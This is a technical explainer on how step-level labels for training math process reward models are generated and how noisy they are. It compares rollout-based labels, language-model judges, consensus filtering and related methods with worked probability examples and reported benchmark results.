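Most of the efficiency comes from reusing rollouts. Every rollout is itself a complete solution, so one that fails gives the algorithm another solution to search, with a beginning that it has already tested. The results form a tree of partial solutions that branch from a common problem. To decide which rollout r from a partial solution s to search next, the algorithm scores each with

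$$Q(s,r) = \alpha^{\,1-\mathrm{MC}(s)} \cdot \beta^{\,\mathrm{len}(r)/L}$$

where MC(s) is the fraction of rollouts from s that succeeded, len(r) is the rollout's length in tokens, and the constants are α = 0.5, β = 0.9 and L = 500. A failed rollout of 500 tokens scores 0.83 if seven of the eight rollouts from the same point succeeded, and 0.49 if only one did. The algorithm therefore favours failures from positions where the model normally succeeds, an idea that Luo and colleagues took from OpenAI's use of convincing wrong answers. A second term, added to Q, favours parts of the tree that the search has seldom visited.

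With the same amount of compute, labelling every step produced 200,000 training examples, while OmegaPRM produced 15 million, or 75 times as many. Binary search alone would account for a factor of 2.5 on a ten-step solution, so most of the remaining gain must come from the tree. OmegaPRM used a random tenth of its examples for training. *MM-PRM* (2025), which covers math problems with images, ranks this kind of tree search as the most effective way to generate step labels at scale.

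### How often is a hard label wrong?

Let p be the chance that one rollout from a given prefix reaches the reference answer. If the N rollouts are independent, all of them fail with probability (1 − p)^N, so

$$\Pr(\text{hard label} = 1) = 1-(1-p)^N$$

Earlier, we assumed a value of 0.10 for the pen problem after "20 − 12 = 9", meaning that the completer corrects the mistake one time in ten. With N = 8, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.9⁸, or 57%, so the wrong step is more likely than not to get the label "correct".

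A correct step in a hard problem can get the label "incorrect". If the completer solves the problem from that step only 5% of the time, all eight rollouts fail with probability 0.95⁸, or about 66%.

Sampling more rollouts doesn't solve this, as the chances of a positive label show:

| Step | p | N = 4 | N = 8 | N = 16 | N = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, on a hard problem | 5% | 19% | 34% | 56% | 81% |
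| Wrong, but sometimes repaired | 10% | 34% | 57% | 81% | 97% |

More rollouts make the hard label more accurate for the correct step but less accurate for the wrong one, because as N grows, the label becomes positive for any step from which success is possible at all. In Wang and colleagues' manual check, hard labels similarly became less accurate once N exceeded 4, apparently because of false positives.

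Soft labels have the same problem. With many rollouts, they settle at 0.10 for the wrong step and 0.05 for the correct one, so no threshold on p can accept the correct step and reject the wrong one. Telling them apart requires other information, such as a reading of the step itself or the probability of success before it. In the pen problem, the probability of success dropped from 0.90 to 0.10 at step 4, whereas in the hard problem it may have been 0.05 all along.

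These errors also compound over a solution. Suppose the first error is in step 6, which has p = 0.10, and the five correct steps before it each have p = 0.30. Each correct step gets a positive label with probability 94%, so all five do with probability 74%. Step 6 gets a negative label with probability 43%. Hard labels therefore locate the first error correctly about 32% of the time.

Binary search tests fewer steps than labeling each step separately, so it has fewer chances to make a mistake, but one wrong result can place the first error far from its true position. Suppose the first error in a ten-step solution is in step 2, and each rollout from steps 2 to 5 has a 10% chance of repairing it. With eight rollouts per step, a search that begins at step 5 has a 57% chance of finding a success there and moving to the wrong half. Labeling each step separately puts the first negative label after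 step 5 only if steps 2 to 5 all get false positives, which happens about 10% of the time.

### Hard labels or soft ones?

A soft label keeps information that a hard label discards, since one success in eight rollouts and eight in eight both become a hard 1. It is less clear whether a PRM benefits from this information. Wang and colleagues found no substantial difference between verifiers trained on soft and hard labels. Luo and colleagues found soft labels clearly better, with the PRM trained on them classifying 70.1% of steps correctly, compared with 63.3% for hard labels. A third version, trained to predict which of two alternative next steps had the higher success fraction, reached 64.2%. Luo and colleagues describe the test set only as a small one built from MATH test problems. If its labels also came from rollouts, the result is not surprising, because it shows that soft labels are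 better for predicting rollouts.

Zhang and colleagues at Qwen ran the comparison on a larger scale and got a different result. In their first trial, with eight rollouts per step, hard and soft labels gave the same ProcessBench F1, 40.2. They then trained PRMs on 3 million examples with each kind of label and again found little difference. Next they applied consensus filtering, which keeps only solutions where the rollouts and a language-model judge place the first error at the same step, and 1.5 million examples remained. On the filtered data, hard labels did substantially better than soft ones on ProcessBench and in best-of-8.

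Zhang and colleagues think hard and soft labels gave similar results before filtering because noise hid any difference between them. They give two reasons why hard labels did better after filtering. First, whether a step is correct is a fixed fact, so a label that expresses a future probability adds noise. For example, many fully correct steps get soft labels below 1, which makes it harder for the PRM to separate good steps from bad. Second, eight rollouts give only a crude estimate of that probability. If the true value is 0.5, the fraction of successes has a standard deviation of about 0.18. More rollouts would reduce this, but they doubt that the improvement would justify the extra computation.

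The filter probably contributed to the result. It compares the first error the judge finds with the first step from which no rollout succeeded, so it keeps a solution only if its hard labels agree with the judge. The soft labels of the same solutions still vary with the difficulty of the problem. The experiment is good evidence for hard labels once a second check has removed the doubtful ones, but it provides little evidence about whether to use hard or soft labels when only rollouts are available.

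### Where should the threshold be?

A hard label can also require more than one successful rollout. Zhang and colleagues also trained PRMs on the 3 million examples with thresholds from 1/8 to 7/8, in steps of 1/8. Performance on both tests fell as the threshold rose. They recommend treating a step as incorrect only if all eight rollouts fail, and they used this rule in the rest of their work.

They report the pattern without explaining it, but the binomial calculation suggests a reason. The table shows a step's chance of getting a positive label from eight rollouts, depending on how many must succeed.

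| Step | p | 1 success needed | 2 needed | 4 needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, but sometimes repaired | 10% | 57% | 19% | 0.5% |
| Correct, on a hard problem | 5% | 34% | 6% | under 0.1% |
| Correct, on a fairly hard problem | 30% | 94% | 74% | 19% |

A higher threshold removes false positives quickly, but it also rejects many correct steps. If the threshold is four successes, a correct step with p = 30% gets a negative label about four times in five. Since most steps in a typical dataset are correct, an overly strict threshold can easily create more errors than it removes. Zhang and colleagues also discard every step after the first negative label, so a false negative also removes the rest of the solution from training.

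This explanation is a conjecture, and the best threshold may depend on the completer. A completer that very often repairs mistakes would produce more false positives, so a stricter threshold might be better despite its drawbacks.

### Where the noise lies

*SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025) measured these errors on ProcessBench. It used four open models from the Llama and Qwen families as completers, sampled eight rollouts per step, and compared the first error implied by the rollouts with the one marked by human experts. Each completer also attempted every problem 16 times from the start. The success rate over these attempts, which the paper calls the completer's "self-confidence" on the problem, estimates V₀, the starting value, rather than how sure the model is.

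Rollouts usually placed the error too early on problems where the completer had low self-confidence. These are the false negatives in the calculation above, where the completer fails from a correct prefix. With the Qwen completer, errors placed too late were concentrated on problems it could solve well, presumably because it repaired the mistake and carried on. With Llama, they were spread more evenly across problems.

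Overall, labels were less noisy on problems where self-confidence was high. Even on those problems, the completer's labels often put the error at the wrong step, usually slightly too late.

SCAN uses these findings to reduce the number of rollouts. If a solution has the right answer and the model usually solves the problem, SCAN accepts the whole solution as correct without any rollouts. It runs rollouts only on solutions with wrong answers, and only for problems on which the model's self-confidence is high.

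It also treats the steps just before the apparent error as doubtful, because the real error is often there. Let t* be the first step from which no rollout succeeds, c_t the success fraction after step t, and SC the self-confidence. The label is

$$\hat{y}_t = \begin{cases} \min\left(c_t / \mathrm{SC},\, 1\right) & \text{if } t^{*} - t \le d \\ \mathbb{1}\left[c_t > 0\right] & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

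With d = 2, the two steps before the apparent error get soft labels and earlier steps get hard ones. Setting d to 0 gives hard labels throughout, and a very large d gives soft labels throughout. Ding and colleagues found that both settings performed worse than d = 2.

Dividing by SC corrects for the strength of the completer. Suppose half of the rollouts from a step succeed. If the completer solves the problem 80% of the time from the start, the step gets 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.63, which suggests something has gone wrong. If it solves the problem only 50% of the time, the step gets 1. The ratio supplies some of the information p lacks, because it compares the chance of success after the step with the chance at the start. But it can't detect a harmless false statement. In the pen problem, "12 is a third of 20" leaves the value at 0.90, above the starting 0.80, so the step would still get 1.

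A PRM trained this way on about 101,000 examples, labelled by a completer with 1.5 billion parameters, reached an average ProcessBench F1 of 56.8. Adding examples from two other completers, for 197,000 in total, raised the score to 59.1. A PRM trained from the same base model on PRM800K scored 56.5. The abstract of *SCAN* reports an improvement from 19.9 to 59.1, but 19.9 is the score of the untrained base model prompted to act as a judge, not of a PRM trained on ordinary rollout labels, so the difference overstates the effect of the noise reduction. In a separate comparison, though, the soft labels near the error and the division by SC both improved on ordinary rollout labels.

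The average also hides a weakness in judging correct solutions to hard problems. On the two Olympiad-level parts of ProcessBench, the PRM trained on the larger set accepted only about half of the fully correct solutions, while the one trained on PRM800K accepted about 87%. Training on rollout labels may teach a model to reject correct work on hard problems, although SCAN's choice of problems should have limited this.

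### Spending rollouts where they are needed

Using a fixed number of rollouts per step wastes computation on steps from which the completer almost always succeeds or almost always fails. Ma and colleagues' Adaptive Monte Carlo Search (AMCS) starts with 6 rollouts per step and adds more, up to 32, while the estimate remains uncertain. It sorts the rollouts into three groups by their length and the probability the model assigned to their tokens, and stops before 32 once the success rates within the groups are stable enough.

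The groups affect only how many rollouts the method draws. Its final estimate weights each group's success rate by the group's size, which gives the same number as dividing all successes by all rollouts.

On average, AMCS used 20 rollouts for steps with values between 0.4 and 0.6, and about 7 for steps below 0.2 or above 0.8. Ma and colleagues compare this with a fixed budget of 16. The allocation makes sense for the soft labels they use, because the variance of a success fraction, p(1 − p)/N, is largest when p is near one half. It would be a poor choice for hard labels, which depend on whether p is zero or merely small, because AMCS samples least in that region. With 7 rollouts, a correct step with p = 5% would get a negative hard label 70% of the time.

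The resulting PRM guided four language models through test problems better than several other PRMs did. Those scores call for caution, because Ma and colleagues state that they generated their training data from problems in GSM8K and MATH500. MATH500, the 500 test problems that OpenAI had kept for evaluation, is also one of the benchmarks on which they report results.

### A low success fraction as a warning

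*Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses the success fraction to decide which labels to trust. It studies a dataset of 565,000 solutions to problems with images, containing 3.17 million steps. Each step has 16 rollouts and a hard label that is positive if any rollout succeeds. Only 3.57% of the steps are labeled negative.

Li and colleagues call positive labels that rest on very few successes "pseudo-positive". They argue that these rollouts often succeed by accident, for instance because the model later corrects itself, and that the labeled step is actually wrong. The binomial formula makes this plausible. If the completer recovers from a wrong step 10% of the time, that step has an 81% chance of getting a positive label from 16 rollouts.

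To test the idea, they trained PRMs on different quarters of the data. A random quarter did worst. A quarter of the solutions with the lowest average success did better, probably because the PRM saw more errors, with 12.6% of steps negative. A quarter that favoured solutions with both positive and negative steps did best. It had a similar share of negative steps, 11.0%, but a higher average success fraction, 0.72 compared with 0.60. This fits the claim that weakly supported positives do harm, but the two sets also differ in how errors are distributed among solutions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect.

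Their theoretical argument models noise as a random flip of the true label with probability η. Suppose an ideal model gives a step probability q of being correct. The average squared size of the training update from that step is then proportional to

$$(1-4\eta)\,q(1-q)+\eta$$

Without noise this is q(1 − q), which is largest for the steps about which the ideal model is least certain, and those steps are the most informative for training. As η grows, this part shrinks and a constant amount of noise replaces it. At η = 0.25, uncertain steps produce no larger updates than obvious ones. For simplicity, the analysis assumes the same η for every step and in both directions. But rollout errors depend on p, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that the real noise varies from step to step.

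Their selection method scores each solution by how evenly it mixes positive and negative steps and by the average success fraction of its positive steps. For one of the two models they tested, training on the top-scoring tenth of the data worked as well as training on the full set. This is partly because the dataset is highly redundant, since even a random quarter came fairly close.

Zhang and colleagues found that a single successful rollout should be enough to label a step positive. This is consistent with the method of Li and colleagues, which treats such weak positives as suspect but doesn't turn them into negatives. It instead leaves out solutions that contain many of them, which avoids mislabelling correct steps on hard problems but makes those problems rarer in the training data. OmegaPRM's filter and SCAN's preference for high self-confidence also make hard problems rarer, so all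 three methods get cleaner labels partly by concentrating on problems that the completer can already solve.

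## How do language-model judges and mixed methods label steps?

Unlike rollouts, a language-model judge labels steps by reading them. Developers give the model the problem and the solution and ask it to check the reasoning. This takes one reply per solution instead of several rollouts per step, and it works without a reference answer. The labels depend on how well the judge can check mathematics, so several teams combine judges with rollouts or human labels.

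### What Qwen's judge had to do

Zhang and colleagues had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a general-purpose model, label 860,000 solutions. Each request contained one problem and one complete solution with numbered paragraphs. It omitted the reference answer, so the judge, unlike OpenAI's labellers, could not compare the solution's final answer with it to learn that there was an error to find.

Under the prompt, the judge had to verify the paragraphs in order, recalculating if necessary, to check that each was "logically and mathematically valid". When it found an error, it had to describe it, explain its cause, suggest a correction and conclude "Incorrect", skipping the remaining paragraphs because they might depend on the error. If it found no error, it analysed every paragraph and concluded "Correct".

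A program can extract the labels from this reply. If the judge stops after paragraph 3 and concludes "Incorrect", paragraphs 1 and 2 are good, paragraph 3 is bad, and the rest have no label. The labels therefore record prefix correctness, and labeling stops at the first error, as in OpenAI's phase 2. But there is no neutral rating, and a step doesn't have to be useful or easy to check to count as good. In the pen problem, the judge should accept step 1, which only announces a plan, and reject step 3, the false aside that 12 is a third of 20.

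The judge might not notice the aside, though, because it recognises error-free solutions much better than it finds mistakes. On ProcessBench, it passed more than 90% of error-free solutions in each of the four parts. It located the first error in 62.8% of flawed GSM8K solutions, but in only 36.6% of flawed solutions to Omni-MATH's Olympiad-level problems. On hard problems, its labels will therefore miss many errors, whereas labels from rollouts often mark correct steps as wrong.

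Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they reply, locate more errors than other models, but some also reject more error-free solutions. Zhang and colleagues report that QwQ-32B-Preview located 55.7% of the errors in the Omni-MATH solutions but accepted only 68.0% of the error-free ones. OpenAI's o1-mini located 74.8% of the errors and accepted 91.7% of the error-free solutions.

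### Other prompts, other errors

A judge's labels also depend on how its prompt defines an error. *Unveiling Chain of Step Reasoning for Vision-Language Models with Fine-grained Rewards* (2025) uses GPT-4o to rate steps as Good, Neutral or Bad. A Neutral step is relevant but has "minor flaws or gaps". If the final answer is wrong, only Good steps count as correct. OpenAI's PRM800K also has three ratings, but its neutral steps are usually correct and merely add nothing. Merging the two datasets by rating name would therefore mix harmless steps with slightly faulty ones.

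*SCOPE-RL* (2026) uses a judge only on solutions that reached the right answer. GPT-4.1-mini receives the problem, the reference answer and the full reasoning, divides the reasoning into steps itself, and gives each step one of five labels. One label, "reversion", marks steps where the solving model needlessly doubts or abandons correct reasoning. Such a step may contain no false statement, so Qwen's judge could accept it.

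### Consensus filtering

Since judges and rollouts tend to make different mistakes, agreement between them is some evidence that a label is right. Zhang and colleagues use this to filter their data:

1. Sample eight rollouts after every step and find the first step from which none succeeds.
2. Ask the judge, separately, for the first error in the same solution.
3. Keep the solution if both methods point to the same step, or if neither finds an error. Otherwise discard the whole solution.

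Filtering kept only about 40% of the 860,000 solutions, or roughly 344,000. A PRM trained on these scored much higher on ProcessBench than one trained on all the rollout labels, and about the same as one trained on all the judge's labels. The three PRMs performed nearly the same in best-of-8 selection.

Filtering matched the performance of the judge's labels with 40% of the training data, but it didn't reduce the labelling work, because every discarded solution still required eight rollouts per step and a judge's reply. The experiment also doesn't show that filtering produces a better PRM than a judge alone.

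The team's released PRMs, which were trained on filtered data, did better. The 7-billion-parameter model reached an average ProcessBench F1 of 73.5, compared with 61.2 for the much larger judge that had helped to filter its data, so a PRM can outperform a judge used to filter its labels. But the released model also had far more training data, about 1.5 million annotations according to Pala, Sharma and colleagues (2025) in *Error Typing for Smarter Rewards*, so filtering alone can't explain its score.

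### Which solutions disappear

Some disagreements between a judge and rollouts come from noise, but others occur even when both methods work perfectly, because the judge marks the first incorrect step and rollouts mark the first step after which sampled completions no longer reach the correct answer. The filter discards both kinds of disagreement.

The pen problem shows that a judge and rollouts can disagree even without noise in the labels. A careful judge marks step 3, the false aside, while rollouts point to step 4 or step 5, so the filter drops the solution. The filter can keep the solution only if the judge misses the aside and marks step 4, and the solution then enters the training set with the false step 3 labelled correct.

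Suppose the solution had contained the aside but ended with the right answer, 8 dollars. Rollouts would almost certainly reveal no error, so the filter would keep the solution only if the judge found none either. The filter therefore removes most right-answer solutions in which the judge detected a flaw and keeps those in which it missed one, so nearly every right-answer solution that remains has only positive labels.

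The released 7-billion-parameter PRM trained on such data is comparatively good at finding errors even when the answer is right. It located the error in 56.0% of the Omni-MATH solutions in ProcessBench that reach a right answer by flawed steps, compared with 28.2% for a PRM trained on PRM800K. Presumably it learns what errors look like from failed solutions and can then recognise them in solutions with right answers.

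Like the selection rules of OmegaPRM and SCAN, the filter makes hard problems rarer in the training data, because it drops a correct solution whenever all eight rollouts from one of its steps fail. Correct but unhelpful steps pass the filter easily, since they contain no errors and don't ruin the chance of success, and they keep the same positive label as useful steps.

### Letting the judge see a rollout

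*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) uses a language-model judge to correct rollout labels. The judge receives the problem, the earlier steps, the step in question and a continuation of it. It must mark the step incorrect if the continuation "corrected a flaw" in the step, even if the final answer is right. Self-corrections unrelated to the step don't count against it.

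Suppose a rollout follows "20 − 12 = 9" with "Wait, that should be 8" and finishes correctly. The judge can then see from the continuation exactly what was wrong with the step. The false aside in step 3 is harder to catch this way, because a rollout will probably neither use nor correct it, and the judge must then find the error without help from the continuation. The comparison also can't help the judge recognize a correct step if every rollout from it fails, because there is no successful continuation to show.

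### Splitting the label into three questions

A single label has to record both whether a step is sound and whether it helps. Pala and colleagues separate the two in PathFinder-PRM, whose training data has three yes-or-no labels for each step:

- *Mathematics* is 0 if the step contains a faulty calculation, a misapplied formula or an invalid implication.
- *Consistency* is 0 if the step conflicts with the question, an earlier step or an established constraint.
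- *Correctness* is 1 only if the step is free of errors and also contributes optimally to the solution.

These definitions give the following labels for the pen problem. The last row shows the variant in which the solution adds the price to the banknote.

| Step | Mathematics | Consistency | Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| "We need the cost … then the change" | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| "4 × 3 = 12" | 1 | 1 | 1 |
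| "12 is a third of 20" | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| "20 + 12 = 32" | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Most of the data comes from PRM800K. A positive human rating becomes (1, 1, 1) and a neutral rating (0) becomes (1, 1, 0), so neutral steps count as free of errors. This follows the appendix of OpenAI's paper, but it hides any doubt that a labeller expressed by rating a step neutral.

A negative rating doesn't show which kind of error the labeller saw, so the team had a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, assign all three labels to negatively rated steps. They discarded its answer if it was (1, 1, 1), which contradicts the human rating. The rule still allows (1, 1, 0), the combination used for neutral steps. That combination may be right for a true step that OpenAI's labeller rejected as too hard to verify, but the rule also accepts it when the judge marks a real error only as unhelpful.

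The team added about 55,000 samples with rollout labels to about 345,000 from PRM800K. When a step had a positive rollout label, the team kept the sample only if the judge labelled it (1, 1, 1). When the rollout label was negative, the judge's labels had to include at least one 0.

PathFinder-PRM first predicts the mathematics and consistency labels, then uses those two predictions as additional input to predict correctness. Its average F1 on ProcessBench was 69.5, or 65.2 when trained only on the PRM800K part. On PRMBench, a test with over 83,000 step labels that covers subtler faults such as redundancy and circular reasoning, it scored 67.7, compared with 65.5 for Qwen's released 7-billion-parameter PRM.

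Most of the gain comes from judging errors before overall merit, and separating math errors from consistency errors adds little. Merging the two error types lowered the PRMBench score only to 67.3, while predicting everything in one pass lowered it to 64.9. However, the one-pass version was better at detecting redundant steps, scoring 57.9 against 52.1.

### Giving every step the final answer's label

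In *FreePRM*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) label every step correct if the final answer is right and incorrect if it is wrong, without using a judge or rollouts. DeepMind trained its ORM on the same kind of labels in 2022. *FreePRM* adds a way to train on them as if many were wrong.

Labelling every step by whether the final answer is right mislabels many steps. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) had the steps of 1,000 solutions by the model Qwen3-8B judged separately from the final answer. In solutions with right answers, 18.2% of the steps were wrong, and in solutions with wrong answers, 49.9% were correct. Some of those correct steps may come after an error and would still be bad under prefix correctness, but the early steps of a failed solution are often mislabelled.

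*FreePRM* therefore predicts three probabilities for each step, "right", "wrong" and "buffer", which add up to 1. The buffer absorbs doubt about the label. Let ŷ be the copied label and β a random switch that is 1 with probability p_buffer and 0 otherwise. The loss for a step is

$$L = -\hat{y}\,\log\left(p_{\text{right}}+\beta\,p_{\text{buffer}}\right)-(1-\hat{y})\,\log\left(p_{\text{wrong}}+\beta\,p_{\text{buffer}}\right)$$

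For example, the correct step "4 × 3 = 12" gets the copied label "incorrect" if the solution fails later. Suppose the model gives this step a probability of 0.6 for right, 0.1 for wrong and 0.3 for buffer. The loss is −ln 0.4, or 0.92, when the buffer counts and −ln 0.1, or 2.30, when it doesn't. The buffer thus reduces the loss when the model's prediction differs from a wrong label. If the buffer always counted, the model could minimize the loss for any label by putting all the probability there, so whether it counts is chosen at random. The last step gets no buffer and a larger weight, because its correctness is most closely tied to the final answer.

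*FreePRM*, trained on the Math-Shepherd solutions without their step labels, reached an average ProcessBench F1 of 53.0. A PRM from the same base model, trained on Math-Shepherd's rollout labels, scored 28.9. The result is striking because FreePRM's labels require almost nothing beyond the reference answers, but the buffer explains only a small part of it. In tests with a fifth of the data, the random switch raised F1 from 28.5 to 34.3, and the extra weight on the last step raised it to 49.1. F1 also varied erratically with the amount of data, falling from 49.1 with 20% of the solutions to 41.7 with 40% before gradually recovering, so differences of a few points may not mean much.

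The method works best when similar steps occur in both successful and failed solutions, because their conflicting labels then partly cancel out. If a false step usually accompanies a right answer, the labels contain no evidence that it is false. The buffer doesn't help either, because it responds to the model's uncertainty, not to whether the labels are correct.

### Measuring how a step changes the expected answer

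A language model can also estimate how likely an answer is without generating a full continuation. It assigns a probability to any given text, so one can ask how probable the reference answer is with and without a particular step. Lee, Hong and Lee (2026), in *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information*, turn the difference into a label:

$$r_i=\log\frac{p(A\mid q,s_i)}{p(A\mid q)}-\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\log\frac{p(\tilde{A}_m\mid q,s_i)}{p(\tilde{A}_m\mid q)}$$

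Here q is the question, sᵢ is the step, A is the reference answer, and Ã₁ to Ã_M are plausible wrong answers (M = 4 in the experiments). The score is high if the step makes the reference answer more likely and the wrong ones less likely.

Suppose the correct answer is 8 and the only wrong answer is 9. In this invented example, the step "20 − 12 = 9" lowers the probability of 8 from 0.20 to 0.05 and raises that of 9 from 0.10 to 0.40, so its score is ln 0.25 − ln 4, or −2.77. A step that changes neither probability scores 0. The team averages the scores over several wordings of the prompt and rescales them to between 0 and 1, with the median step at 0.5.

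Compared with eight rollouts per step, this cut labelling time by 84% and the number of generated tokens by 98%. PRMs trained on the same 80,000 solutions reached an average ProcessBench F1 of 34.6 with the new labels and 27.7 with rollout labels. The savings in time and tokens are more convincing than the improvement in quality, because Lee and colleagues set each PRM's threshold to the value that gave the best F1 on the test data. The chance that the PRM scores a random correct step above a random incorrect one, a measure that needs no threshold, was nearly the same for both, at 0.765 and 0.759.

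When the score left out the wrong answers and used only the reference answer, that chance fell to 0.419, which is worse than guessing. Scores for the first steps of a solution were also noisy, because those steps are far from the answer. Using rollouts for the first steps and the new score for the rest raised F1 to 36.8 and still cut the time by 70%.

This label measures progress more than correctness. A true but redundant step would get a low score because it hardly changes the expected answer, as would the false aside about a third of 20. An unjustified guess that happened to be right would score very well. The formula as written also compares the step only with the question, not with the earlier steps, so a step whose value depends on them may get a low score.

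### Using a model's own expectations

The labels in *FreePRM* and those of Lee and colleagues still require reference answers. Gadetsky and colleagues do without them as well. They insert a "+" after each step that they suppose correct and a "−" after the supposed first error, then measure how strongly a language model expects those marks. For a first error at step j, the score is

$$S(j)=\sum_{t<j}\log p_t^{+}+\log p_j^{-}$$

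where p⁺ and p⁻ are the probabilities that the model gives to the two marks. The prompt asks for prefix correctness, since every step after an incorrect one must also get a "−".

Suppose the model gives "+" a probability of 0.90 after step 1 of the pen problem and 0.95 after step 2. It rejects the aside in step 3 with probability 0.40 and "20 − 12 = 9" in step 4 with probability 0.80. The probability that the first error is at step 3 is then 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.40 = 0.34, and the probability that it is at step 4 is 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.60 × 0.80 = 0.41. Step 4 scores higher because the model's probability of rejecting the aside was too low.

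To get more reliable scores, the team evaluates about thirteen solutions together, so that the model can use the earlier ones and their marks as examples. It then trains a PRM by reinforcement learning to choose error positions with high joint scores. However, the joint score can also be high regardless of the content if every solution is marked as having its first error at step 1, or if every solution is marked as having no error. The team therefore subtracts a penalty when more than about three quarters of the positions in a batch are of these two types.

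With Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, joint training raised the average ProcessBench F1 to 48.4, from 37.2 for scoring each solution separately. That baseline is a weak form of judging because the model must answer with a single mark and can't write out an analysis. Sun and colleagues list the same model at 52.2, above the trained PRM, when it acts as a critic with majority voting over several replies.

In best-of-8 selection, the unsupervised PRM averaged 60.1%, and a PRM trained on human labels for the same solutions averaged 60.0%. But all ten PRMs in the comparison fell between 60.0% and 60.8%, so the test could hardly have revealed a difference. The main risk is that the training signal has no outside check, so if the scoring model rates a false step as correct, the PRM is trained to do the same.

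### Building the errors in

Some researchers create faulty reasoning themselves, so they already know where the errors are. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) starts from symbolic logic problems, with matching correct and faulty chains of reasoning, and has a language model translate each step into ordinary English. Its error types include a missing prerequisite, a rule applied in the wrong direction, circular reasoning and a redundant step, which Qwen's judge would accept and PRM800K's labelers would usually rate neutral. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) similarly generates step labels from planning problems written in a formal language, and reports that adding them to the training data improves step-level evaluation both in mathematics and in other domains.

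The formal problem determines these labels, so they don't depend on a judge's ability or on whether a completer happens to reach the right answer. A translation can still obscure or accidentally correct the intended error. The errors are also limited to those the designers thought of, which may differ from the ones language models make on their own.

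## How is a correct step that does not help labelled?

Model-written solutions contain many steps that are true but contribute nothing. Under local or prefix correctness, such a step is labelled correct. PRM800K includes a neutral rating largely for these cases. Several later schemes give a step credit only if it improves the chance of reaching a right answer.

### Five kinds of unhelpful step

An unhelpful step may restate the problem, stall, make a true but irrelevant remark, try a sensible approach that fails, or head into an obvious dead end. In the pen problem, "Ana has 20 dollars" is a restatement and "12 is an even number" is a true but irrelevant remark. "First we should find the price of a pencil" is an obvious dead end, because the problem mentions no pencils. The earlier attempt to factor x² + 14x + 36 using whole numbers is a sensible approach that fails.

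| Kind of step | First-mistake label | PRM800K | Hard rollout label | Soft rollout label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restating the problem | correct | 0 | correct | hardly moves |
| Stalling | correct | 0, or −1 if it clearly should have stopped | correct | hardly moves |
| True aside | correct | 0, or −1 if off-topic | correct | hardly moves |
| Sensible approach that fails | correct | +1 | usually correct | may fall |
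| Obvious dead end | usually correct | −1 | usually correct | may fall |

The labels in the rollout columns are for a problem that the completer can often solve. The first-mistake column includes "usually" because of DeepMind's condition about undoing a step. An annotator would probably not mark the remark about pencils as a mistake, because a solver can ignore it. A judge that checks only whether each step is valid, like Qwen's, should accept all five kinds of step.

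Only OpenAI's labellers had to separate these cases, and their ratings depend on more than usefulness. The failed factoring attempt gets a higher rating than the harmless aside, and the dead end gets the same −1 as a false statement. In phase 2, the dataset therefore records the dead end as the solution's first error, even if nothing in it is false.

Step 1 of the pen problem, "We need the cost of the pens and then the change", is labelled correct under DeepMind's scheme and most likely 0 under OpenAI's. If the completer succeeds 80% of the time both before and after this step, as we assumed, all eight rollouts will fail only about once in 390,000 attempts, so the hard label is practically certain to be "correct". The soft label should be about 0.80, but with eight rollouts its standard deviation is 0.14, which would hide any small benefit of announcing a plan.

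That 0.80 mostly reflects how easy the problem is for the completer. An equally empty opening line would get a soft label of about 0.05 on a problem that the completer solves one time in twenty. A PRM trained on soft labels therefore learns to score empty steps high on easy problems and low on hard ones.

### The same line, repeated

Whether a step helps can also depend on how many similar steps came before it. In OpenAI's example of finding the last digit of 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, each new power of 2 is rated Great until the cycle of last digits is clear, and Okay after that.

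First-mistake labels stay the same along this list because every line is true. Progress could reproduce the change without a labeller having to choose the line where it occurs. Suppose a weak completer solves the problem 30% of the time at the start, 70% when given the powers up to 2⁸, and still 70% when given those up to 2¹². The early lines then have a total progress of +0.40, and the later ones have zero. But a completer that can already use the cycle without these lines would succeed from the start, so every line would show zero progress, including those that OpenAI's labellers were supposed to rate Great.

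### What the neutral rating changed in practice

Users of OpenAI's PRM must decide how to count the neutral rating. If the model gives step 1 a probability of 0.25 for positive, 0.70 for neutral and 0.05 for negative, the step scores 0.95 when neutral counts as good and 0.25 when it counts as bad. The four best-of-1860 results from Lightman and colleagues, mentioned earlier, are easier to compare side by side:

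| | Product of step scores | Minimum step score |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral counts as good | 78.2% | 77.6% |
| Neutral counts as bad | 77.4% | 77.8% |

The test set has 500 problems, so the best and worst rules differ by only four problems. Counting neutral steps as bad lowers the score slightly with the product and raises it slightly with the minimum, so these results give no reason to prefer counting them as good or as bad.

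This is a little surprising, because the two ways of counting neutral steps can give very different scores. Three steps like step 1 multiply a solution's score by 0.86 if neutral counts as good, and by 0.016 if it counts as bad. But if every candidate opens with the same kind of remark, the factor is the same for all of them and the ranking doesn't change. If candidates differ in wordiness, a pool of 1,860 may well contain both wordy and concise solutions with right answers, so either rule can select one.

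The treatment of neutral steps therefore hardly matters when selecting among finished solutions by their final answers. The test can't show whether it matters when the scores influence what the generator writes, because best-of-N gives full credit to a padded solution with the right answer, and OpenAI's team deliberately did not train the generator with reinforcement learning. All four rules also use the same trained PRM, so the comparison doesn't show whether collecting a third rating improved that PRM.

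The long runs of neutral steps in OpenAI's abandoned phase 1 procedure are a hint that such steps matter more during generation.

### Comparing success before and after a step

One way to lower the label of an unhelpful step is to compare the completer's success rate after the step with its success rate before. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *GenPRM*, argue that a positive step should be "both correct and beneficial". They divide one success rate by the other and label the step correct if the ratio reaches a threshold ε:

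$$P_t = \frac{V_t}{V_{t-1}}, \qquad \hat{y}_t = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } P_t \ge \varepsilon \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

They estimate the values with 32 to 128 rollouts per step, using more on problems that the completer rarely solves. With the values assumed earlier for the pen problem, the labels are:

| Step | Value before | Value after | Ratio | Label, ε = 0.8 | Label, ε = 1.0 |
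|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. "We need the cost … then the change" | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.00 | correct | correct |
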